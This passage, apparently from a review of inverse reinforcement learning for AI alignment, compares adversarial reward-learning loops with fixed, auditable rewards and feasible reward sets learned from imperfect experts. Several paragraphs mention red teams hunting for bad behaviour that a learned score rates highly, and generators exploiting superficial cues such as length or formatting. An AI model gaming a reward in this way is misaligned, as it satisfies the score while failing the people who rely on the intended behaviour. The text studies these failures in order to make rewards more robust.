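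The paper instead proposes learning a score directly from expert data to measure how typical a situation is of the expert. Human experts and automated "red teams" then search the score for flaws and patch them. Because the score isn't tied to any one policy, people can inspect it, edit it and reuse it. The paper illustrates the proposal with a three-dimensional toy world but doesn't compare it with the loop in experiments.

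Some of the evidence supports their diagnosis. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that RARO's critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training, so the final reward depends on when training stops. When Zeng and colleagues reused a learned reward to train a disabled robot, the robot scored far lower than it did when trained with the true reward.

The argument for the loop is that it tests the reward on behaviour the learner produces. When a score is fitted only to expert data, nothing corrects its errors on other behaviour. In Malomgré and Simoens's toy world, the score was wrongly high in one region, and it took an audit to find the error. Their red teams look for bad behaviour that scores well, much as the forward step does in every round.

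Bou and colleagues add that the judge's task gets harder in a useful way. At first the judge can recognise generated answers by their length or formatting. Once the generator learns to match the demonstrations in both, the judge has to find deeper differences. With a fixed reward, the generator could keep exploiting any superficial cue the reward included.

The two positions can be combined. Training without stored answers failed because the critic saw mostly the latest policy's behaviour. A reward trained against everything the learner has tried depends less on where training stopped, and a developer can then freeze and audit it. RARO's critic, trained this way, was useful after training. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each problem and the critic chose between them in a knockout tournament, accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. But the critic judged the policy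 it had trained with, on the same kind of problem. A different model may find high-scoring behaviour that the first one never tried, so switching models requires at least a few more rounds of the loop.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) returns to a set-up close to the 2004 one. It describes each response by a small set of features and trains a light classifier on them to separate demonstrations from the model's own responses. The resulting reward improved models both when used to choose among finished responses and when used for further training. A person can read and check such a reward much more easily than a neural critic, though it misses anything the features leave out.

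### What imperfect demonstrations can identify

Since many rewards explain the same behaviour, another approach is to keep all of them. The *feasible reward set* contains every reward that is consistent with the demonstrations. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, define it for several imperfect experts. For each expert, the user states a number $\varepsilon_i$, the most by which that expert may fall short of the best policy. A reward $r$ stays in the set if

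$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_i) \le \varepsilon_i \quad \text{for every expert } i.$$

Here $V_r$ is the value scaled by $1-\gamma$, and the rewards are nonnegative and add up to 1. The conditions are linear once the program includes a value for each state, and finding the set requires no policy training.

In the example with three endless loops, the reward is a list of the values of A, B and C. The usual expert takes A in 60% of runs, B in 30% and C in 10%. If this expert must be exactly optimal, all three values must be equal. If the expert may fall short of optimal by up to $\varepsilon = 0.1$, both $(0.5, 0.4, 0.1)$ and $(0.4, 0.5, 0.1)$ are possible, so the data don't show whether A or B is better, but they rule out $(0.1, 0.4, 0.5)$. Adding a second expert who always takes A, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, also rules out $(0.4, 0.5, 0.1)$.

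Adding an expert cannot enlarge the set of rewards, and Kim and colleagues show that it can shrink the set towards the rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if no expert is close to optimal. This depends on the experts making different mistakes. In their main test, the agent crosses a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts, and each expert knows only one portal. They measured how far the truly best policy falls short of optimal under the learned reward. As the number of experts rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. For a maximum entropy method it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fits the combined behaviour of experts who all miss most of the shortcuts.

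This measure can't rule out constant rewards, which get a perfect score of zero and always belong to the feasible set. Kim and colleagues avoid them by picking the reward under which the experts outperform a known bad policy by the largest margin. This resembles the first inverse step of the 2004 algorithm.

Their test on a language model is more convincing, because a constant reward would score only 50% there. The task was to solve arithmetic problems by calling five tools, and each expert knew how to use one. With all five experts, the learned model ranked a perfect response above one with a mistake 75% of the time. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%.

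However, the user has to supply the numbers $\varepsilon_i$, and the theorems assume that they are large enough to keep every target reward in the set. If an expert is worse than the user believes, the set may exclude the true reward. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with large values and reducing them while monitoring performance on validation data, which again means testing the reward on behaviour.
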